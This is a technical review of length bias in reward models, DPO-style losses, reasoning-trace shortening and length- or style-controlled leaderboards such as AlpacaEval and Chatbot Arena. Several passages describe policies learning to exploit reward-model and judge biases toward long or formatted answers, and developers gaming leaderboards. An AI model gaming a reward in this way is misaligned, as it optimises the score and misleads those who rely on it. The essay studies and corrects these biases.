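Measuring the correlation between length and score across many prompts can also hide a length bias or create the appearance of one. For example, a reward model might give answers to "When did the war end?" about 3 points and answers to "Why did the war start?" about 1 point. The second question needs longer answers, so length and score are negatively correlated overall. Yet the model might still score longer answers to each question higher than shorter ones. Preference training compares answers to the same prompt, so the gap in scores between the two questions has no meaning.

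A more defensible goal is for length to make no difference when the content stays the same. A longer answer can still win because it contains more. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) adopt a version of this goal for mathematics, where extra words should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. The goal is harder to apply to open-ended questions, where researchers have to judge whether two answers have the same content.

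### Detecting over-correction

An over-corrected reward model picks a short answer even when the longer one is better. Fein and colleagues tested for this with school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length (184) and a wordy correct answer (477). A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

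An older DeBERTa-based reward model did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models did worse in that case because they sometimes preferred the shorter wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can create the opposite bias.

The usual correlation check would not have revealed this. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, one of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had a positive correlation of 0.27 between score and length. A developer who saw only that number might have penalised length further and made the problem worse.

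Fein and colleagues correct both kinds of error by editing the reward model's internal activations. They subtract the average activation for concise correct answers from the average for wordy ones, which gives a direction associated with wordiness. They then remove each answer's component along that direction before the model computes its score. Across five reward models, the average absolute correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

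*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) applied the curve-fitting correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* to the same five models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models then favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one.

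Correcting for length can also cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a reward model and length penalties of different strengths. With the strongest penalty, responses shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy held steady on a multiple-choice test but fell from 56% to 41% on open trivia questions, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The researchers suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score poorly. The result comes from one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

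Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends partly on the language model trained against the reward, because different models start out producing different answers. The researchers recommend trying the corrected reward with at least two starting models, either in a short training run or to select the best of several sampled answers, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery together. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to establish that a correction had succeeded.

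### Rubrics and other alternatives to a preference score

The corrections above apply a general rule about length to every prompt. A rubric instead lists what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. A person or a language model writes the list, and a judge checks the answer against it:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

For a request to explain opportunity cost to a teenager, the rubric might give 3 points for a correct definition, 2 for an everyday example and 1 for a length under 150 words. A correct 400-word explanation with an example would then score 5 out of 6. Adding another paragraph would not raise the score unless it met a new criterion. For a request for a detailed contract review, the rubric could drop the word limit and list the clauses to cover.

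Rubrics can still favour length, because a long answer has more chances to meet each criterion. A rubric that lists only things to include encourages the model to include everything. The rubric also needs criteria that penalise irrelevant material, and the judge has to apply them regardless of the answer's length or formatting. Lamparth and colleagues' proof also covers rubric scores, so a developer would still have to check how training against the rubric changes answers.

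*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) proposes another alternative, FLIP. A model reads only the answer and tries to reconstruct the instruction that prompted it. The reward measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original instruction. Off-topic padding should lower the reward because it makes the reconstruction less accurate, and the researchers saw no growth in answer length during GRPO training. On-topic padding might not lower the reward, since an answer that repeats its main point would still make the instruction easy to guess.

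### Why these corrections do not shorten the reasoning trace

Some reward models, like DeepSeek's helpfulness model, score only the final answer. Correcting their length bias cannot make a shorter reasoning trace earn a higher reward. When a checker supplies the reward, there may be no reward model to correct.

Some reward models, called process reward models, score the individual steps of a reasoning trace. *CoLD* (2025) describes a length bias in these models too, and corrects it by subtracting both a penalty proportional to length and a learned estimate of how much the wordy style has inflated the score.

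Even when a reward model is given the reasoning trace, removing its bonus for length only makes the score neutral to length. Favouring shorter traces requires a length penalty, such as the proportional one in *CoLD*.

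## Controlling length in direct preference optimisation, 2023–2026

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no separate reward model in which to correct length bias. The bias can still enter through the preference pairs, so researchers have tried to control it by changing the loss or the data.

### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to raise a reward without letting the model drift too far from a reference model (usually the version trained on demonstrations):

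maximise: average reward − β × drift from the reference model.

A larger β makes drift more expensive. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward / β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rearranging that solution gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

reward = β × log(model's probability / reference model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

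Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [R(chosen) − R(rejected)]),

where R is the logarithm of the probability ratio. Researchers call β × R the implicit reward, because the language model acts as its own reward model.

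The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so R is a sum over tokens. If training makes every token about 2% more likely than under the reference model, R is about 4 for a 200-token answer and 8 for a 400-token answer. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, gives this as the reason that the reward gap between two answers of different lengths partly reflects length.

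The preference pairs are a second cause of longer answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that if chosen answers tend to be longer, making them more likely and rejected answers less likely also makes long answers more likely. But the length difference within pairs is too small to explain the increase on its own. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and on a set of summaries of Reddit posts. In both datasets, chosen answers were on average less than 10% longer than rejected ones, but after DPO the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

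The researchers traced the growth to answers unlike any in the training set. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in the reward on answers that the trained models wrote. The preference pairs constrain the reward only for answers like those they contain, so nothing in the data corrects the model when it starts to favour much longer ones.

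### Adding a cost per token

Park and colleagues proposed a fix that starts by charging the model α for every token:

maximise: average reward − α × length − β × drift from the reference model.

The derivation then runs as before. The best model multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp((reward − α × length) / β). Solving for the reward leaves an extra α × length on the other side, and the loss becomes

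loss = −log sigmoid(β × [R(chosen) − R(rejected)] + α × [chosen length − rejected length]).

The new term discourages length, despite its plus sign. The sigmoid gives the probability of the rater's choice, and the new term attributes part of that choice to length. A pair therefore changes the model less if the longer answer won, because the formula already predicts that result fairly well, and more if the shorter answer won, because the formula predicts the wrong result. Park and colleagues compare this to giving each pair its own learning rate.

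At the same β, adding the length term shortened answers considerably and made no statistically significant difference to win rates. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour longer answers, so keeping the win rate steady with shorter ones is a good result. Among models whose answers had similar average lengths, those trained with the length term and a low β had win rates up to about 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than those trained with only a high β to keep answers short.

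However, the implicit reward still tended to be higher for longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues note that length explained 19–37% of the variation in reward on the models' own answers in 11 of the 12 settings where Park and colleagues used the length term.

The developer also has to choose α, and cannot do so from votes alone. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that votes can show how much more one rater favours long answers than another does, but not how much of their shared preference is bias. If every rater likes long answers, the votes look the same whether length is useful or all the raters overvalue it. The paper's method learns a bias term for the raters during training and, by default, leaves the model about as inclined to write long answers as the reference model was. Ferrara and colleagues describe the choice of default as a normative decision that cannot be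 derived from the labels. On votes from 227 human annotators, the method removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality.

### Averaging over tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and score an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × average(chosen) − β × average(rejected) − γ).

The margin γ requires the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected answer by a set amount. The researchers recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

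Averaging over tokens matters because each token's log-probability is negative or zero, so the sum falls as an answer gets longer. Training on the sum would have to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to rank a long chosen answer above a short rejected one. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

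DPO is less prone to length bias than a method that simply sums log-probabilities, because it compares each answer's probability with the reference model's, which also falls with length. The rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO.

A lower correlation did not reliably shorten answers. On AlpacaEval, a Llama 3 8B model's answers averaged 1,899 characters before either method was applied, 1,825 after SimPO and 1,837 after DPO. A Gemma 2 model's answers grew from 1,571 characters to 1,833 with SimPO. SimPO did improve quality at a given length, with a length-adjusted win rate 3.8 to 6.4 points above DPO's across four setups. The win rate of length-regularised DPO ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 2.3 above.

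Developers can also keep the reference model and average the log-ratio R over tokens, as *Limite 1B* does. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the loss calculates the likelihood of an answer and reports outputs 10–40% shorter.

### One pair under three losses

Suppose one answer has 400 tokens and the other has 200, and the reference model gives both an average log-probability of −1.00 per token. Partway through training, both averages have risen to −0.98, so the gain per token is the same for the two answers.

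With β = 0.1, DPO gives the longer answer an implicit reward of 0.8 and the shorter one 0.4. Length-regularised DPO with α = 0.01 also accounts for the 200-token difference in length. It adds 0.01 × 200 = 2 to the reward difference between the preferred and rejected answers if the longer one was preferred, and subtracts 2 if it was rejected. Under SimPO, with β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the two answers have the same average log-probability per token, so only the margin γ remains.

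The table shows the value inside the sigmoid and the resulting weight, which is one minus the sigmoid of that value. A pair with a higher weight has more effect on the model.

| | Value if the longer answer won | Weight | Value if the shorter answer won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.4 | 0.60 |
| Length-regularised DPO | 2.4 | 0.08 | −2.4 | 0.92 |
| SimPO | −0.5 | 0.62 | −0.5 | 0.62 |

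The weights can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each loss scales its updates differently. Length-regularised DPO gives a win by the shorter answer about 11 times the weight of a win by the longer one. SimPO gives both the same weight, so if raters mostly chose long answers, the model can still learn to write at length. Ordinary DPO also gives the shorter answer's win somewhat more weight here, but only because the longer answer's extra tokens have already given it a lead.

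### How the Olmo 3 developers filtered their pairs

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the most detailed account of length control in a released model. The family includes Olmo 3 Think, which writes a reasoning trace, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The length control described here applies to Olmo 3 Instruct, so it affects the text users read.

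The preference pairs came mainly from two sources. In the first, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a range of models, and the developers paired a highly rated answer with the worst one. In the second, they used no judge and assumed that a large model would write the better answer. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, about one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected one.

Both methods favoured longer answers, since the judge tended to prefer them and the larger model tended to write them. The chosen answer was longer by at least 538 tokens in about a fifth of the judged pairs, and by at least 564 tokens in about a fifth of the others.

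The developers limited the gap to 100 tokens, but only for ordinary chat and conversations with several turns. They tried several cutoffs, took the best model for each, and chose among those models by comparing benchmark scores with answer length and trying the models themselves.

A filter is a cruder version of the length term in the loss. At the start of training, when the model and the reference model are identical, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. Adding the length term with α = 0.01 would reduce the weight to 0.27 for a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and to 0.004 if it is 564 tokens longer, which is close to deleting the pair. The length term also gives more weight to pairs whose chosen answer is shorter, which a filter cannot do. After filtering, the chosen answer can still be the longer one in most of the remaining pairs.

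Filtering substantially shortened the model's responses. After DPO, the model trained on filtered pairs also scored lower on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, than the one trained on unfiltered pairs, even though the filter did not apply to the mathematics pairs. The model may have carried its shorter style over to mathematics, where a model without a separate reasoning trace has to do its working in the answer. In informal "vibe tests", the developers almost always preferred the model with shorter responses, and they decided to put usability ahead of the benchmark scores.

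They then ran reinforcement learning from two DPO models. One had the best average score but no length control. The other gave shorter answers and scored slightly lower, but had done better in the informal trials. The model with shorter answers ended up with better results and improved more steadily on most benchmarks, while the other showed signs of instability earlier. The table shows the released 7-billion-parameter model at each of its three stages.

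| | After demonstrations | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

DPO with length control still improved performance in mathematics a great deal. The gain at that stage was smaller than without length control, but reinforcement learning more than made up the difference.

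Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the 7-billion-parameter model benefited because its responses could not exceed 8,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, so using fewer tokens per step let it fit more useful work into the limit. If they are right, the benefit should shrink as the limit rises. The evidence for readability is also thin, because the developers judged it themselves, knowing what they were trying to achieve.

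### Shortening reasoning traces with pairs of correct solutions

A length gap between chosen and rejected answers is usually unwanted in chat data, but developers can create one on purpose to shorten reasoning traces. The model solves the same problem several times, a program checks the results, and the developer pairs a short correct solution with a long correct one, marking the short one as preferred. Because both are correct, the label mostly reflects length, and training on many such pairs makes shorter traces more likely.

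Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, tested how little data this needs. They had two small reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, each write 16 solutions to each of 1,389 mathematics problems. DeepSeek had trained both models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The longest solutions were less accurate, but the researchers caution that this does not show that length causes errors, since a model that is struggling tends to write more. The 7-billion-parameter model could exceed 90% accuracy with solutions of about 2,200 tokens, though its solutions averaged 7,000.

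The researchers kept only problems that the model had solved in all 16 attempts, which left 988 for the larger model. For each problem, the shortest solution became the chosen response and the longest became the rejected one. Training used 400 of these pairs over 50 steps.

Their loss, Length Controlled Preference Optimization (LCPO), uses the average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. It converts that average back into a probability p, which is the typical probability of a token in the response, and compares the odds p / (1 − p):

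loss = −log sigmoid(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected)).

If p is 0.80 for the chosen response and 0.75 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 3. The sigmoid then gives 4 / (4 + 3) = 0.57, and the loss is 0.56. The preference for short responses comes entirely from how the researchers built the pairs, because the formula does not reward brevity.

Hong and colleagues chose this form because a model learns a preference slowly by imitating the short solutions. An imitation loss approaches zero only when the model is nearly certain of every token, which is unrealistic for a solution of 2,000 tokens. LCPO only requires the chosen response to have higher odds than the rejected one. An earlier method, ORPO, combines the same comparison of odds with an imitation term, which LCPO in effect removes.

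The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results after 50 steps with each method. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and GSM8K contains school-level ones.

| | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4,223 | 91.8% | 1,677 |
| Imitation of the chosen solutions | 91.0% | 3,844 | 89.4% | 805 |
| DPO | 92.0% | 2,823 | 92.8% | 1,059 |
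| SimPO | 91.8% | 3,750 | 92.9% | 1,687 |
| ORPO | 91.2% | 3,137 | 91.4% | 988 |
| LCPO | 91.4% | 2,033 | 93.0% | 796 |

LCPO shortened responses the most, but the comparison with SimPO may be unfair. The researchers trained SimPO at one-tenth of LCPO's learning rate, and 50 steps at that rate may have been too few to change the model much. Ordinary DPO, trained at the same rate as LCPO, removed a third of the tokens on MATH-500 with almost no loss of accuracy, so much of the benefit seems to come from the preference pairs themselves.

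Across six mathematics benchmarks, LCPO shortened responses by an average of 54% for the larger model and 57% for the smaller one. Average accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for the larger model and rose by about 0.1 for the smaller. The larger model's biggest loss was on AIME 2024, where accuracy dropped from 51.5% to 48.8%. On programming tasks, the larger model's responses were 34% shorter and slightly more accurate. Sampling and training together took about 10 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 560 for a method that used reinforcement learning to shorten traces. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only on mathematics and tested only small models.

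How much the responses shortened depended on which problems the training pairs came from. Training the larger model on pairs from problems it always solved shortened its MATH-500 responses by 52%. With pairs from problems it never solved, in which both responses were wrong, they shortened by 26% and accuracy was left at 92.0%, so the model can evidently learn to be brief from pairs that contain no correct solution.

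### Fixed pairs and the trade-off between length and quality

Those results also show a weakness of offline pairs, which developers collect before training and do not update. When both responses in a pair are correct, or both are wrong, the loss has no term for accuracy. If the model starts to skip steps it needs, its new mistakes do not appear in the pairs, and training continues to favour the short responses. Developers can detect the problem only by testing the model, and can then stop training early or choose an earlier version.

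The developer also fixes the trade-off between length and quality when building the pairs. In LCPO, a chosen solution that saves 50 tokens gets the same label as one that saves 5,000. The selection of problems reflects what the original model could solve, even though the model's abilities change during training. In length-regularised DPO, α can give larger length gaps more weight, but it sets the same penalty per token for every prompt. A developer who later wants longer explanations for beginners, or shorter traces for easy problems only, has to select new pairs or change the loss, then retrain.

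Repeated rounds of DPO partly address this because each round uses new pairs, but they also give a length bias more chances to grow. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested repeated DPO with either a length penalty or the length term from Park and colleagues, and found that each reduced length only to a limited extent.

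## Rankings that adjust for length and formatting, 2024–2026

Developers usually train several versions of a model and release the one that does best in tests. If a test favours long answers, a wordier version has an advantage even if nothing in its training rewarded length. A developer who has corrected a reward model or a DPO loss for length bias can therefore bring the bias back when choosing which version to release.

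Two rankings strongly influenced chat models. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, so developers can test a new version cheaply. Chatbot Arena relies on public votes. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were using its scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

Lambert describes developers using preference training to raise their AlpacaEval scores without comparable gains on Chatbot Arena, which was harder to game. He sees length corrections as a patch for that incentive, because they let models with shorter, useful answers win. Both rankings introduced length corrections in 2024.

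### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval gives each tested model 805 instructions, which a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, also answers. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The original developers did not control for length because people had shown similar biases in the data they analysed. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's biases further than human raters would probably have allowed. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's decisions:

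P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model term + length term + instruction term),

length term = φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences).

The model term measures how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The coefficient φ measures how much length matters in that model's comparisons. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each further increase in length has less effect.

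The second step sets the length term to zero and averages what remains over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = average of sigmoid(model term + instruction term).

Suppose φ is 1 and a model is exactly as good as the baseline, but its answers are one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.76, and the model wins 68% of comparisons. At two standard deviations, it wins 72%. The length-controlled win rate is 50% in both cases.

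To test the correction, the researchers told models either to be as concise as possible while including all necessary information or to answer in as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates for three of the six models.

| | Concise | No instruction | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
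| Mixtral 8x7B, original | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The spread between the three versions, relative to each model's average, fell from 25% to 10%. The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral but much less well for Claude 2.1, which could still gain 12 points by switching from concise to detailed answers, down from 15 before the correction. Some of that gap may be deserved, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

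The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were short at an average of 1,140 characters, climbed 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with the developers having exploited the length bias.

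A developer can also try to exploit the correction by cutting most answers to a few characters and keeping the full text only where the model does well. The regression then attributes the short answers' losses to their length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the original win rate was 3.7%, but a simple length correction raised it to 25.9%. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ lowered it to 12.2% and had almost no effect on models whose answers hadn't been manipulated.

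### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena already used the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into scores, with one strength value per model. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind the site, added four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the method, which amounts to

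P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + sum of coefficient × style difference).

Each style difference is (A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value), rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. If model A beats model B in 55% of votes, the value inside the sigmoid is 0.20. If A's answers are also one unit longer on the rescaled measure, with identical formatting, length contributes 0.25 to that value, so A's strength is 0.05 below B's. The formula predicts that A would win 49% of votes at equal length, putting it behind B.

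The adjustment moved some models many places in the ranking. In the table, models can share a rank because the site treated scores as tied when their margins of error overlapped.

| | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
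| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On the site's harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh.

The coefficients depend on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists includes much of the effect of length. The coefficients could also include the effects of features that LMSYS did not measure.

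### The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on the voting site, by then called LMArena, and attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that Meta's experimental Llama 4 model ranked second on LMArena, or fifth with style control. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed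 out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental.

The standard version of Maverick ranked 32nd a week after the release. The Decoder cautions that many models had very close scores, so the drop in rank overstates the difference. Even so, style control had lowered the experimental version by only three places. The four style features probably missed some of what voters liked about the experimental version, though the two versions may also have differed in content.

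Tone may also influence votes. That same month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and a rating of each answer's tone to the regression. Answers with a very positive tone won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones. After all the adjustments, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient for emojis was slightly negative, so Maverick's emojis probably didn't win it votes.

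A developer can also benefit from a ranking's biases without training for them, by privately submitting many versions and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion (2025)* describes undisclosed private testing and selective reporting on LMArena's leaderboard, and argues that unequal access to its data let some developers overfit to the leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the figures, including the share of open models on the leaderboard, which it puts at 40.9%, not 8.8%.

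### The site's rules in late 2026

The site, now called Arena, still uses style control. Its *FAQ* describes a Bradley-Terry model with extra features for style, and the company has published the code. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, the leaderboard for models that search the web returned to the ordinary formula by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. The changelog runs to October 2026 and lists no later reversal.

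Arena has since used the same technique to adjust for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each effect. It also limits repeated prompts and removes two kinds of votes: those in which the user tried to identify the model, and those from people with statistically anomalous patterns.

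Companies can still test unreleased versions under codenames. According to Arena's FAQ, only released models that meet its policy get public scores. If voters saw a model before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules make it harder to advertise one model's score while releasing another, but a company can still try several styles in private and release the most popular one.

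### What the adjustment removes

The main objection to these rankings is that they discount useful detail as well as padding. If voters prefer a model because its longer answers tell them more, the regression attributes part of that success to length and subtracts it. The same objection applies to length penalties on reward models.

The length coefficient would measure the effect of length alone only if length varied independently of everything else voters care about. Since each model has its own strength value, the coefficient depends largely on whether a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's. But an answer may be longer because there is more to say. LMSYS calls its analysis observational and notes that step-by-step reasoning could make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that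 of quality, but the later work on tone was also observational.

AlpacaEval's length-adjusted score also does not predict how a model would do if it actually wrote shorter answers, because shortening them would change their content. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable way for a model to influence the judge, and describe the comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption.

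Lambert argues that style is part of an answer's value because how a writer presents information affects what readers get from it. His example is Starling Beta, a 2024 model that moved up ten places on Chatbot Arena after preference training. Its answers became longer in a way he thinks helped the people judging them. Fully adjusting for length would probably have removed some of its gain in rank.

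Defenders can reply that the adjusted ranking need not measure everything readers value. LMSYS presented its adjusted results alongside the original ranking so that people could see the effects of style and substance separately. A length adjustment also discourages padding even if its coefficient poorly estimates padding's effect, though it also penalizes models whose extra length is useful.

The best evidence for removing the length effect from AlpacaEval is that doing so raised its correlation with Chatbot Arena. The comparison used Arena votes without style control, so the votes still reflected people's own preference for longer answers. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the GPT-4 judge had favoured length more than the voters did. But it doesn't show that length should count for nothing, and removing only part of the effect might have matched the votes even better.

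### Testing reward models with style held fixed

Writing the same answer in several styles can avoid some of these problems, and *RM-Bench (2024)* does this to test reward models. Each of its roughly 1,330 prompts has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. According to *AdaJudge (2026)*, the test compares every correct version with every incorrect one, making nine comparisons per prompt. Three are "easy" because the correct answer has the more elaborate style, three are "normal" because the styles match, and three are "hard" because the incorrect answer is more elaborate.

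A reward model that judged answers only by style would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong. If it chose at random on the normal ones, it would average 50%, the same as a model that chose at random on all of them. Revealing the bias therefore requires scoring the hard comparisons separately. A preference for detail does not justify the errors on hard comparisons, because the more detailed answer in each is wrong.

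In 2024, even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer. Implicit rewards from models trained with DPO identified the right answer more often than scores from ordinary reward models did.

The more widely used *RewardBench (2024)* has 2,985 pairs of answers covering chat, reasoning and safety. Some pairs control for style indirectly, such as those that compare correct code with buggy code, but the benchmark does not systematically vary the style of the same answer. It also became less informative as models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF (2024)* found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

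Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced the original RewardBench with *RewardBench 2*, a harder test built on new prompts from people. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original, and the new scores correlated highly with results when developers used the models. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the test as 1,865 cases, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%.

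Researchers were still using all three tests in 2026. They measure different things, and a high score on RewardBench 2 does not rule out a length bias. Hard comparisons like RM-Bench's would not catch the over-correction that Fein and colleagues found, because the wrong answer in them is always the more elaborate one.

### Do model judges still favour length?

The judges used in these benchmarks have changed since 2024, but the concern remains. *Style Outweighs Substance*, presented at a 2025 conference, found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of whether preference training had improved a model. In September 2026, Weng, Bi and colleagues still said in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* that longer responses can score higher without a matching gain in quality.

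Their results show that a reasoning model's judged scores can rise while its score on another measure falls. They trained GLM-4.7-Flash against a reward model with no length control. On two sets of open-ended prompts, with GPT-4.1 judging the responses, its scores rose from 28.3 to 60.2 and from 47.5 to 80.6. On IFBench, which uses programs to check whether a model has followed precise instructions, its score fell from 53.0 to 40.1. Responses across the three benchmarks grew by about 10%.

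This does not show that GPT-4.1 was rewarding length, because the trained model may have become better at writing and worse at following precise instructions. When Weng and colleagues added a form of length control, responses were 32% shorter, yet the two judged scores hardly changed, to 59.3 and 81.8. High scores therefore did not depend on long responses.

But their measure of length includes the reasoning trace, so most of the reduction could have come from the trace, with little change to the answer. A cleaner test would give current judges the same final answer with and without padding, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with reward models in 2025. It would also count the trace's tokens separately.

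The main rankings do not account for how much a model reasons before it answers. Dubois and colleagues and LMSYS both designed their adjustments before OpenAI released o1, to compare the answers that a judge or voter reads, so a model that reaches the same answer with half the reasoning scores no higher under either adjustment.

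## Adding preference training to reasoning models, 2025–2026

A developer who adds preference training to a reasoning model has to decide whether to score the trace, the final answer or both, and whether to do this training before or after training on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek described its choices for DeepSeek-R1 in a January 2025 report, which it later revised. Other developers have since made different choices.

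### Making DeepSeek-R1's traces readable

Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero on correctness alone had produced long, hard-to-read traces that mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek's first remedy was a set of readable demonstrations. It sampled several solutions per problem from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and used DeepSeek-V3 to tidy the traces and translate them into the language of the question. For a later round of fine-tuning, it collected about 600,000 reasoning samples, leaving out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. For general questions, it asked for traces with short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no Markdown formatting, and it included no trace for simple greetings such as "hello".

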